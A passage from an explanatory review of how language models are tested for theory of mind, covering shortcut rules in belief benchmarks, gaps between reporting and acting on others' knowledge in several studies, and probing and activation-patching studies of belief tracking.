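| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Each copy improved greatly on the tests it trained on and hardly at all on the others. OpenToM scores stayed between 57 and 62 per cent across the seven copies. One copy answered 91.5 per cent of FANToM's two-choice questions correctly but did slightly worse than before on the list questions, which are about the same conversations. It had learned to answer one form of question without learning to track who knew what in a way it could use for other forms.

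Before training, the model got 65.8 per cent of first-order questions in Hi-ToM right and 34.2 per cent of fourth-order ones. After training only on first-, second- and third-order questions, it got 73.3 per cent of first-order questions right and 94.2 per cent of fourth-order ones. Someone working through what one character thinks another thinks should find longer chains harder. When Sarangi and Salam trained a copy only on fourth-order questions, its first-order score fell to 35 per cent. They concluded that the model was exploiting patterns in the stories.

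### Rules that solve the tests without beliefs

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in eight sets of belief questions. They showed a language model a small sample of questions with their answers and asked it to suggest rules that might predict the answers. They turned each rule into a short program and tested it on other questions from the same set. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They also measured whether superficial features, such as the length of an answer, revealed which answer was right.

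Four of the eight sets had shortcuts, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training:

| Test | Rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Say where the object was when the outermost character left | 95% |
| ExploreToM | Name the only or most prominent room, the last container mentioned or, for questions about the beginning, the first container | 91% |
| FANToM | Say that a person knows if the name appears in a short extract; never choose an answer containing "does not provide" | 86% of the questions the rule covers |
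| ToMi | For "really" or "now", name the last container; for "beginning", name the first | 75% |

The outermost character is the first one in the chain, such as Anne in "Where does Anne think Sally thinks Ben thinks the marble is?" The rule works if Anne leaves before the others. She saw everybody watching the marble until then and knows nothing of what happened later, so she should expect them all to think it is where she last saw it. The rule fails if Ben leaves before her and she then sees somebody move the marble, because she knows that Ben missed the move. Such cases would require the model to consider each character separately, but they rarely affect the answers in Hi-ToM, where the rule scores 95 per cent. On third- and fourth-order questions it is right 99 per cent of the time, which helps to explain why training made the longest chains the easiest.

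The rule doesn't explain all of Sarangi and Salam's results. It also answers most first-order questions, since Anne usually thinks the marble is where she last saw it. A model that had learned this rule from fourth-order questions would not have dropped to 35 per cent on first-order ones. The model that did must have learned some other pattern, which nobody has identified.

The rule of naming the last container scores 75 per cent on ToMi, but this also doesn't show that a model can answer questions about beliefs without tracking beliefs. The rule scores that high because ToMi contains many control questions about the facts, such as "Where is the apple really?", and naming the last container is the proper way to answer those. A single total for ToMi mixes them with the questions about beliefs.

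The shortcut of naming the last container mentioned matters more for ExploreToM, because training on its stories would reward a model for ignoring what the characters missed. This shortcut gives the right answer to 72 per cent of the container questions. The last container mentioned is often where the object ends up, so naming it is close to the egocentric shortcut of answering from the facts.

The effects of this training are consistent with that. When Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ExploreToM, its score there rose from 62 per cent to about 95 with all three training methods they used, but its score on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6 per cent to about 35. The copy that Sarangi and Salam trained on ExploreToM also got worse on Hi-ToM, and its score on FANToM fell from 27 to 14.5 per cent. Guessing between two answers on FANToM would score 50 per cent, so the model was probably favouring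 the answer that fitted the whole conversation, and doing so more often after training.

Shortcuts also make it harder to compare training methods. On ExploreToM, a smaller model did as well as one more than twice its size, and training without written reasoning worked slightly better than training with it. On questions without known shortcuts, the larger model and written reasoning both did clearly better.

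### Training on questions without known shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues found no shortcuts in the other four sets, which include OpenToM and ToMATO, a set of questions about conversations. They then compared three ways of training a model on OpenToM. In supervised training, the model learns from the right answers and writes no reasoning. The other two methods use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for right answers. In one, the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and in the other it gives only the answer.

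| Training on OpenToM | First-order questions | Second-order questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 45.7 | 46.4 |
| Supervised, answers only | 95.0 | 77.3 | 83.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, no reasoning | 92.7 | 79.0 | 78.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 95.0 | 87.7 | 89.1 |

The overall score also includes questions about characters' attitudes, such as whether someone is pleased that an object has moved. Reinforcement learning without reasoning scored lower overall than supervised training, so the best result depended on both reward and written reasoning. Supervised training on worked examples of reasoning might have narrowed the gap, but the researchers didn't try it.

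The written reasoning seems to have been useful. When the researchers removed the final answers and gave the rest to the untrained model, its score rose from 46.4 to 74.7 per cent. About half of the trained model's genuine mistakes came from losing track of whose mind or which object the question was about, for example by saying what Ben thinks when asked what Anne thinks Ben thinks.

To check for shortcuts that they had missed, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 change a few words in each story so that the right answer changed too, for instance by replacing "like" with "dislike". After supervised training, accuracy dropped from 83.1 per cent on the original stories to 66.0 on the rewritten ones. With reinforcement learning and written reasoning, it dropped from 89.1 to 81.2. If a model gets a share *a* of the originals right and a share *c* of the rewritten stories, it must get at least *a*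 + *c* − 1 of the pairs entirely right. Dividing by *a* gives the smallest possible share of its correct answers that stayed correct after the change:

(0.891 + 0.812 − 1) / 0.891 ≈ 0.79

The same calculation gives 0.59 for supervised training. Both models therefore responded to the decisive words in most of the questions they got right, and written reasoning made this more reliable. Some of the remaining errors came from rewritten stories that had no clear answer.

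A high score on OpenToM after training on OpenToM doesn't show that a model will do well on other tests, so Zhong and colleagues also tested their models on ToMATO and ExploreToM. The model trained with written reasoning improved from 67.5 to 70.4 per cent on ToMATO and from 62 to 71 per cent on ExploreToM. Supervised training lowered the ToMATO score to 56.8 per cent and raised the ExploreToM score only to 63.5 per cent. The first model's gain on ExploreToM is larger but less convincing than its gain on ToMATO, because ExploreToM has shortcuts and the model could have improved there without tracking beliefs any better. It gained less than three points on ToMATO, compared with almost 43 on OpenToM.

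Transfer to more deeply nested questions within the same dataset was stronger. A model trained with reasoning on only OpenToM's first-order questions scored 74.3 per cent on its second-order questions, up from 45.7 before training. Unlike the improvement on Hi-ToM, this left second-order questions harder than first-order ones, as one would expect if the model was working through the nested beliefs.

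Sarangi and Salam's experiments don't prove that a seven-billion-parameter model can't learn something more general, because all their training sets had shortcuts. When the same starting model was trained on better questions, it learned something that transferred, though much less than its score on OpenToM would suggest.

### What right answers can establish

The BigToM results are good evidence that current models can answer simple questions about false beliefs. Half of the questions involved a true belief and half a false one, so a model would get only about half of them right if it always answered from the facts or always treated the character's belief as out of date. Scores of 93 to 99 per cent rule out both strategies. The models could still be using a more complicated rule, and BigToM was not among the sets that Zhong and colleagues examined.

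A test is harder to pass by accident if its stories come in pairs that differ only in what a character saw, and a model gets credit only for answering both correctly. A model that followed either of the two habits would then score zero. The best models in the study by Trott and colleagues got 74.5 per cent of single passages right. With equal numbers of true and false beliefs, that score is compatible with getting anywhere from 49 to 74.5 per cent of such pairs right, so reporting results by pair would give considerably more information about the models.

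New stories also help, but only until somebody publishes them and later models train on them. Outsiders usually can't check what a commercial model was trained on. A developer who has trained a model on belief questions can at least test it with different stories and a different form of question, chosen so that shortcuts that work on the training questions don't work on the test.

Wrong answers also need careful interpretation. A model can fail a fourth-order belief question just because it loses track of events in a long story, which control questions about the facts would reveal.

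However good the stories are, asking "Where does Sally think the marble is?" tells the model that Sally's belief matters. People who ask a program for help seldom mention what somebody else believes, so the program has to detect that the belief matters without being told. The role-playing models answered correctly when asked what a character could understand, then revealed the secret anyway. On the SimpleToM test, models similarly often state correctly what a character knows but mispredict what the character will do. A correct answer shows that a model can infer a belief when asked, but not that it will take that belief into account unprompted.

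## Tests in which a model must act on what another knows or sees

People who can say that Sally thinks her marble is in the basket will usually act on it too, for instance by telling her that Anne has moved it. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that researchers can't assume the same of language models. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent thinks or does, from functional theory of mind, the ability to choose one's own actions well in response. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this difference the "Knowing-Doing Gap".

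Riemer and colleagues measure functional theory of mind by regret, which is the reward a model missed by not playing the best possible policy against its particular partner:

regret = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the model's reward in round t, and r*ₜ is what the best policy would have earned in that round. In the simplest test, a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that makes the same move every time. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against a partner that always plays rock, the best policy is to play paper, which earns 1 point per round. A player that moves at random earns 0 on average, so its regret averages 1 per round.

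Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly predicted its partner's next move 96.8 per cent of the time. If it had always played the best reply to its own prediction, its regret would have been about 0.05 per round. Its actual regret was 0.97, hardly better than random play. The version Meta trained further for conversation was slightly less accurate, at 92.1 per cent, but played slightly better, with a regret of 0.86.

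The training objective is a likely explanation. A model that predicts "rock" after seeing it forty times is continuing a sequence, as it was trained to do, and that training did not reward winning. The result shows a gap between predicting a partner's move and acting on the prediction. It does not show a gap between understanding a belief and acting on it, because the partner in this game has no beliefs to track. The models are also several generations old.

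### Knowing that Mary is unaware and predicting what she does

In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar gap using 1,147 two-sentence stories about everyday life. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked separately whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether this was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

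| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

GPT-4o rated choices like Mary's as unreasonable in about 85 per cent of the stories, judging people by facts they had no way of knowing. In another story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what the neighbour would do, it used the fact that the toolbox contained a snake to predict that he would keep his distance and call animal control, but its reasoning left out whether he knew about the snake.

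When the prompt included a model's own earlier answer about the character's awareness, GPT-4o's score for predicting behaviour rose from 49.5 to 82.8 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0 to 96.9. Telling the models to think step by step raised the scores only to 62.8 and 77.2. The models could use the character's ignorance when the prompt included it, but often didn't consider it otherwise. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MindPower*, found a similar pattern when GPT-4o had to choose actions for a household robot. Writing out what the robot and the person perceived, believed and wanted raised its accuracy from 0.82 to 2.91 per cent, which is still close to zero, and ordinary step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference.

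The gap in *SimpleToM* may be smaller than it looks in the table. The main character is unaware of the important fact in every story, so a model could get every awareness question right by always answering "no". *SimpleToM* has no paired stories, such as one in which Mary opens the can first, to rule this out. The question about whether she acted reasonably is also ambiguous, since buying mouldy crisps is a bad idea whether or not the buyer knows they are mouldy. A model trained to give good advice may answer what Mary *should* do when asked what she *will* do, a confusion that Bloom and German also suspected in children. But Gu and colleagues report that people answered the three questions more consistently than the models did, so ambiguity probably isn't the whole explanation.

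A model that predicts Mary's behaviour is only answering a question about somebody else. To test functional theory of mind as Riemer and colleagues define it, researchers have to let the model itself act.

### Choosing the same word as a partner

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a short game to test whether a model can act on what another player knows. Two copies of the same model are each given a profession and a list of four words. They can't communicate, and they win only if they choose the same word. In one scenario the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are *fabric*, *scalpel*, *stitches* and *bicycle*. The instructions explain to both players who knows whose profession, and the best choice depends on this.

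| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | *stitches* | Nearly 100% | Under 50% |
| Only the tailor | *scalpel* | Nearly 100% | 20–30% |
| Neither | *bicycle* | Struggles unless told to consider what the partner knows | 10–30% with that instruction, almost 0% without it |

In the round where only the tailor knows his partner's profession, the surgeon has no idea who her partner is, but she knows that her partner knows she is a surgeon. *Scalpel* is therefore the obvious choice for her. *Fabric* wouldn't stand out to her because she doesn't know a tailor is playing, and *stitches* is a natural compromise only when both players know both professions. The tailor has to realise this and choose *scalpel*, even though it has nothing to do with his own work. If he chooses *fabric* because it is the most obvious word to him,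 he makes an egocentric error and the pair loses.

The surgeon can get this round right by thinking only of herself, so only the tailor's choice tests theory of mind. Most failures came from the player in the tailor's position, who chose either the word for his own profession or the shared one. In one game, the model playing the tailor wrote that the surgeon knew its profession, although it had been told that she did not, and then chose *fabric*.

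When neither player knows the other's profession, two egocentric players choose *fabric* and *scalpel* and lose. Egocentric choices like these were the most common kind of failure in that condition. One model justified *fabric* as "the most iconic and central noun" associated with tailoring, but its explanation didn't address why a stranger would be thinking of tailoring.

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten such scenarios, with three states of knowledge and three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,260 games. Two players guessing at random would both choose the expected word one time in 16, or about 6 per cent of the time. The scores of 20 to 30 per cent are better than chance but still poor.

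Gemini 3.1 Pro's results call for some caution because that model also wrote the scenarios. If it linked a tailor and a surgeon through *stitches* when writing a scenario, it will tend to make the same link when it plays. It also judged the written reasoning of all the models, including its own.

Playing with a copy of itself makes the game easier for a model, as it does for self-play agents in Hanabi. Two copies that always chose the first word in alphabetical order would match every time. Rocca and colleagues guarded against this by counting only matches on the expected word, but when neither player knows the other, the expected word comes first alphabetically in six of the ten scenarios. Copies following this rule would therefore score 60 per cent in that condition, well above most of the models, without reasoning about their partner. There is no evidence that a model used the rule, but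 pairing different models or choosing the unrelated words more carefully would rule it out. Rocca and colleagues plan to pair different models and to test people, whose scores on this game nobody yet knows.

### Sharing what a partner needs to know

The word game takes one move, but the 300 tasks in *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) are longer. They are set in simulated homes, mostly for teams of two or three agents. Each agent has private information, can't enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages. A task counts as solved if everything in the house ends up in the right state. Afterwards, each agent answers questions about what the others know, which gives a literal score for the same task.

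In one task, the team had to put a picture frame on a particular kitchen cabinet. The first agent knew that it was cabinet 43 but couldn't enter the kitchen. The second knew where the frame was but not where it should go. Each agent could send one message. The first agent behaved as if the others already knew the cabinet number, and spent 15 turns on other jobs before sending it. By then it was too late, because the second agent had guessed cabinet 40 and told a third agent to take the frame there.

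Before accepting a task, the researchers checked that agents could solve it when every agent had all the private information. Failures should therefore come mainly from how the agents handled that information, not from trouble opening cupboards or finding rooms. The table gives the average success rate over three attempts at each task.

| Model | Standard tasks: acting | Standard tasks: reporting | Hard tasks: acting | Hard tasks: reporting |
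|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

On the hard tasks, the models correctly reported what their partners knew 45 per cent of the time on average, but completed only about 5 per cent of the tasks. Juneja and colleagues emphasise that none of the seven models completed any hard task in all three attempts. This adds little to the averages, because a model with a 5 per cent chance of success at each attempt would succeed three times in a row on only about one task in 8,000. Judging by the percentages, the table seems to cover 40 tasks of each kind.

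On the standard tasks, the seven models averaged about 19 per cent for both acting and reporting, and five of them acted at least as well as they reported. The way the researchers produced the hard tasks helps to explain why a gap appears there. They had an AI agent write new tasks using existing ones as examples. For the hard set, 90 per cent of the examples were tasks that current models had failed, compared with 80 per cent for the standard set. This selects for tasks on which models act badly, but not for tasks on which they report badly, so it can create or widen a gap between the two scores.

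The timing of the questions also matters. An agent that can say at the end of a task what its partner knows may have found this out only in the last few turns, too late to use it. To show that the agent failed to act on something it knew, the researchers would have to question it when it chose its action.

Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In seven cases, an agent withheld a fact its partner needed until after the partner had guessed wrongly, as with the cabinet. In four, an agent wasted scarce messages on the wrong partner or on unimportant news. In another eight, an agent did its job but never told the others. Success depended only on the final state of the house, so this silence would have caused a failure only if a partner's next action depended on the news.

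### The same beliefs as questions and as goals

A fairer comparison would use the same beliefs for both kinds of test. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this by reversing false-belief stories. The model has to give Sally a false belief instead of reading how she came to have one. It can send characters in and out of rooms and move objects, but the characters do nothing by themselves and nobody can lie to them. To make Sally think the marble is in the basket when it is in the box, the model could bring her into the room, put the marble in the basket, send her out and then move it to the box.

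Each task also has a question version, in which the model reads a story that leads to the same beliefs and answers a question about each one. It passes only if it answers every question correctly. The researchers tested six models on 120 sets of goals in five settings, such as a hospital and a hotel, for a total of 600 tasks.

GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of the tasks when it had to act. On the false-belief tasks, Slater and colleagues found no clear difference between its scores for acting and for answering questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about one-eighth as high when it had to act as when it answered questions. If a model passed 80 per cent of the question versions (odds of 4 to 1), a drop of that size would leave it passing about 33 per cent of the versions that require action (odds of 1 to 2).

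Acting is harder than answering questions here, even for a model that can use what it knows, because the model can answer questions about several beliefs one at a time, but its plan has to bring about all of them together. A move that gives Sally the right belief may give Anne the wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have understood each belief but lost track of the plan. GPT-5's result is easier to interpret because it shows that at least one model could use this kind of understanding about as well as it could report it.

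Forty people also did the tasks, moving characters and objects with a mouse. Only GPT-5 did better than them, although its success varied more than theirs across settings. The researchers had excluded anyone who failed two very simple tasks, so the human scores may be somewhat higher than those of people in general. Both people and models were better at giving a character a true belief than a false one.

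### What the monkey sees

Other tests are given to vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested level-2 perspective-taking, which means working out how something looks to someone else. Each picture in their test, FlipSet, shows a white card printed with a few characters, such as *81* or *pond*, and a toy monkey on the far side. The model has to say what the monkey sees, choosing between the answer scored as correct, the characters as the camera sees them, a similar-looking string and an unrelated one.

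The 103 models averaged 9 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and 76 per cent of all their answers matched the camera's view. Taken at face value, this is one of the largest egocentric biases measured in AI models.

However, the keyed answers don't fit the scene. They are the strings rotated 180 degrees on the page, so that *81* becomes *18*, *d* becomes *p* and *pond* becomes *puod*. That would be right for a card lying flat on a table between two people, where one sees a 6 and the other a 9. But the card in FlipSet stands upright, and the monkey faces its back. If the card is opaque, the monkey sees a blank surface. If the print shows through, it sees a mirror image, in which *d* becomes *b*, not *p*.

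This hardly matters for *81*, because its mirror image also looks like *18*. But if the options for *pond* were *puod*, *pond*, a string resembling *puod* and an unrelated string, a model that pictured the scene correctly would not find its answer among them. It might then reasonably choose *pond*, the word printed on the card. The 76 per cent is therefore not a reliable measure of egocentric bias.

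Wang and colleagues also gave 24 of the models two simpler tasks with the same pictures. The models scored 90.4 per cent when they only had to recognise that the monkey's view differed from the camera's. They scored 26.1 per cent, about the same as guessing, when they had to rotate the string without reference to the monkey. On the full task they scored 10.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that models fail to combine the two abilities. They cite Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which always recognised the difference in views and scored 50.5 per cent on rotation, but only 33.9 per cent on the full task.

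This drop may have a simpler cause. Suppose a model can really rotate a share *k* of the strings and guesses the rest from four options. Its rotation score will be

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4

For a score of 0.505, *k* is 0.34. If the model stops guessing in the full task and repeats the visible string whenever it can't rotate it, it will score 34 per cent, almost exactly what Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored. On this reading, the model combined the two abilities as well as could be expected, and its weak point was rotating letters. The study also tested only publicly available models with 1 to 90 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

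### Moving the block that the director means

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) adapted Keysar's Director Task, which adults often get wrong, for nine models in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*. Each picture shows coloured blocks on a table, with a director on the far side and a partition that hides one block from the director. If the director asks for the largest block and the hidden block is the largest, the model should move the largest block the director can see.

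The models correctly identified which blocks the director could see in 71.3 per cent of cases. When asked in a separate prompt which block to move, they chose the right one in only 12.0 per cent of cases and the hidden one in 77.8 per cent. The models could follow the instruction itself, since those the researchers retested scored at least 11 out of 12 when the right block was also the largest or smallest in the model's own view.

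Asking the models about the director's view before asking for the move raised the share of correct moves from 12.0 to 59.3 per cent. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 0 to 12 correct scenes out of 12. GPT-5.4 stayed at 0, and Gemini 3.0 Pro got all 12 right without the extra question. As in *SimpleToM*, many of the models had the necessary knowledge and used it once prompted to.

In October 2026, a team that included three of the same researchers reported the opposite effect in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026). They used 160 new scenes of numbered blocks and asked each model about every scene five times. The prompts they compared differed only in the question about what the director can see. The table gives the percentage of replies in which the model chose the hidden block when the director said "move the largest block".

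| Model | Asked only for its move | Also asked what the director sees | Also told what the director knows and means |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8 | 82.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 52.5 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3 | 78.3 | 7.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | Not tested |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9 | 41.8 | 2.5 |
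| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8 | 20.4 | 18.1 |

Including the question made the six GPT models choose the hidden block more often, by 12 to 88 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Terra moved the right block in 90.8 per cent of replies without the question and in 6.4 per cent with it, although in the latter it mostly reported correctly what the director could see. The results without the question show that the model can usually use what it knows about the director's view, though the results with the question alone would suggest that it can't.

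GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the study, chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies. The researchers always asked it what the director could see, so they didn't directly measure how the question affected its choices. But it chose wrongly so rarely that the question can't have raised its error rate by more than a fraction of a percentage point.

### Why a question about the director changes the move

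Guo and colleagues think the extra question changes how the models interpret the request that follows. They compare this with surveys in which people rate their relationship and then their life as a whole. When the survey introduces the two questions together, people tend to leave the relationship out of the second answer because they have already covered it. Similarly, a model that has just answered a question about the director's view may interpret "Which number will you move?" as a question about its own view, in which the hidden block is the largest.

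Several comparisons support this. Asking how many blocks were on the table changed the GPT models' choices by at most 5.4 points, so answering just any question first doesn't have the same effect. Stating which blocks the director could see had a much smaller effect than asking, so mentioning the director's view isn't enough on its own either. When the final question was which block the director *meant*, asking about visibility first raised the rate of wrong answers by at most 3.6 points. Changing "Which number will you move?" to "Which number does the director want you to move?" made the GPT models choose the hidden block 12 to 76 points less often.

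Researchers can also read the reasoning that Qwen3.8-27B writes before it answers. The share of this reasoning that took "the largest block" to mean the largest in the model's own view rose from 12 to 39 per cent when the question about visibility was present. With the question, the model chose the hidden block 334 times, and in 318 of those cases it had written that the director couldn't see that block. Without the question, it chose the hidden block less often, and in more than half of those cases it had wrongly written that the director could see it. The question therefore also changed the kind of mistake the model made. The written reasoning may not fully reflect how the model reached its answer, but it fits the other results.

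The request is ambiguous because the original prompt specifies which blocks the director can see, but not whether the director knows about the others. A director who had walked round the table earlier might well mean the hidden block. Guo and colleagues removed this ambiguity by adding that the director doesn't know about hidden blocks and so refers only to visible ones. After that, fewer than 1 per cent of replies reported the director's view correctly but still chose the hidden block.

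This shows that the models can follow the rule, but it also makes the task easier by stating what they would otherwise have to infer. Even so, the six GPT models still made mistakes, choosing the right block in 53 to 96 per cent of replies. In most of the remaining mistakes, they chose the visible block with the largest *number* painted on it. They had apparently misread "largest", an error unrelated to anyone's point of view.

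The ambiguity can't explain every wrong choice. In another comparison, the researchers asked the models to list the blocks the director *knows* about. When GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna left the hidden block off this list, they still went on to move it 36 to 47 per cent of the time. They may have taken the request as a question about their own view, as Guo and colleagues suggest, but they would still have misunderstood what the director wanted.

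### When asking helps and when it hurts

Asking GPT-5.5 what the director could see before asking for its move improved its results in the earlier version of the Director Task but worsened them in the later one. In the earlier version, it moved correctly in none of the 12 scenes when asked only for its move, and in 10 of them when it first said what the director could see. In the later version, 92.9 per cent of its replies were right without the extra question and 79.9 per cent with it. The two versions differ in their scenes, labels and wording, and Guo and colleagues say their data can't show which difference matters.

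The models in the earlier version also answered without first reasoning step by step, while those in the later one could reason before replying, and this difference may be important. If a model has to answer at once, it may never work out the director's view unless asked, so the question supplies a missing step. With time to reason, it may already work out that view, and then the question can only change how it understands the request. This would explain why the same model did so badly without the question in one study and so well in the other. Nobody has tested this explanation directly by running both versions with and without reasoning.

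Guo and colleagues' results are a serious problem for tests that ask for a report and an action in the same prompt, but they don't undermine every claim of a gap between the two. *SimpleToM* asks its questions separately, as did Zhang and colleagues, who found that 71.3 per cent of reports and 12.0 per cent of moves were correct. *EnactToM* asks its questions after the agents have finished acting, so the questions can't have influenced what the agents did. The gaps in these studies have to be judged on other grounds, such as how the researchers chose the tasks and whether the question about the action was clear.

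People show such a gap too. Zhang and colleagues used published results to estimate the difference in people between saying what the director can see and choosing the right object. It was about 44 percentage points for adults and between 59 and 72 for children and teenagers, compared with an average of 59 for their nine models.

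## Measurements inside language models

A language model can answer a question about Sally correctly by working out what she saw or by completing a familiar story, and the answer alone doesn't show which it did. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers set during training), researchers can run the model themselves and examine what it computes between the question and the answer.

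Most current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes these lists through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds to the numbers in the lists. Each layer also has many units called attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the list at the last token determines which word the model is likely to produce next.

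### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers train a probe to read activations. They run the model on many stories, each followed by a statement such as "the pitcher contains almond milk", and save the activations *x* at one place in the network. They label each statement true or false from a certain point of view. The probe learns weights *w* and a constant *b* that bring σ(*w*·*x* + *b*) close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones, where σ again turns any number into a probability. If the probe also correctly classifies statements about new stories, the activations contain information about whether a statement is true from that point of view.

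Even if a language model's activations contain information about what someone believes, the model may not use it. To find out what an answer depends on, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

Researchers often test what a model's answer depends on by copying activations between runs. They run the model on two texts, copy some activations from the first run into the same place in the second, and let the second run continue. If the second answer changes in the way researchers would expect from the first text, the copied activations contained information that the answer depends on. In a related method, steering, researchers add a fixed list of numbers to the activations to push them in a chosen direction. Any large change can disturb an answer, so careful researchers also try random changes of the same size.

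### Early evidence

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probes and steering with stories from the BigToM test. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers used some probes to predict whether a statement about the milk was true, and others to predict whether Noor would think it was true.

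In Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, probes on many attention heads separated true statements from false ones. For Noor's view, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a few heads in the middle layers were more than 80 per cent accurate. This comparison may overstate how egocentric the model is. The swap happens in both versions, so the statement naming almond milk is always true and the one naming oat milk is always false. A probe for the facts only has to detect which milk the statement names, while a probe for Noor's view also has to detect whether she saw the swap.

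Zhu and his co-authors then steered the heads the probes had picked out. Pushing them towards "Noor would think this true" had almost no effect, but pushing them in a direction that combined "true for Noor" with "false in reality" worked much better. The table gives the percentage of right answers, and its last column counts only stories for which the model got both versions right.

| Model | Noor sees the swap | Noor misses it | Both versions |
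|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Without steering, Mistral-7B mostly answered according to the facts. Steering doubled its score on false beliefs and modestly lowered its score on true ones, so the activations affect its answers. DeepSeek-7B also improved on false beliefs, by 27 points compared with Mistral-7B's 33, but it got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right hardly more often than before. Steering mostly made DeepSeek-7B more likely to answer that a character's belief was out of date, whether or not it was.

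Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the probing with twelve models and added controls. When they shuffled the labels, the probes' accuracy fell to chance, so the probes were not simply memorising cases. Probes could read the facts almost perfectly from early layers, even in a model with 70 million parameters. A character's beliefs appeared in the middle layers, and more clearly in larger models. Training a seven-billion-parameter model to be a chat assistant raised the accuracy of the probes for these beliefs by up to 29 percentage points.

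Putting ten random tokens before the statement, or adding an irrelevant statement from another story, made the character's view harder for probes to read, while probes for the facts stayed at about 95 per cent accuracy or above. Bortoletto and his co-authors could also correct many wrong answers by steering the model along the average difference between its activations after right and wrong completions. This raised the share of stories for which a 13-billion-parameter chat model got both versions right from 47 to 91 per cent. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) later reported that probes could also read a character's beliefs from LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that takes in video.

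### Looking back at what a character saw

Neither study explained how a model gets from a story to an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps by copying activations, mainly in Llama 3 70B. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Asked what Carla believes is in the cup, the model seems to proceed as follows:

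1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word for each drink, it stores the marks of the character and container that go with it.
3. The question names Carla and the cup, which are both second. Attention heads use these marks to find the drink stored with matching ones, and retrieve its mark, "second drink".
4. In later layers, attention heads use that mark to retrieve the word "coffee".

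Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The model keeps one copy of a mark beside the stored information and another where that information is needed, and attention connects the two copies.

To test the last two steps, they wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, then copied activations from the end of the model's run on that story into the end of its run on the original. When they copied them after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", so the activations already contained the word itself. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, the answer became "beer", which is wrong for both stories. That would be hard to explain unless the activations at that stage carried only "first drink", which in the original story was beer.

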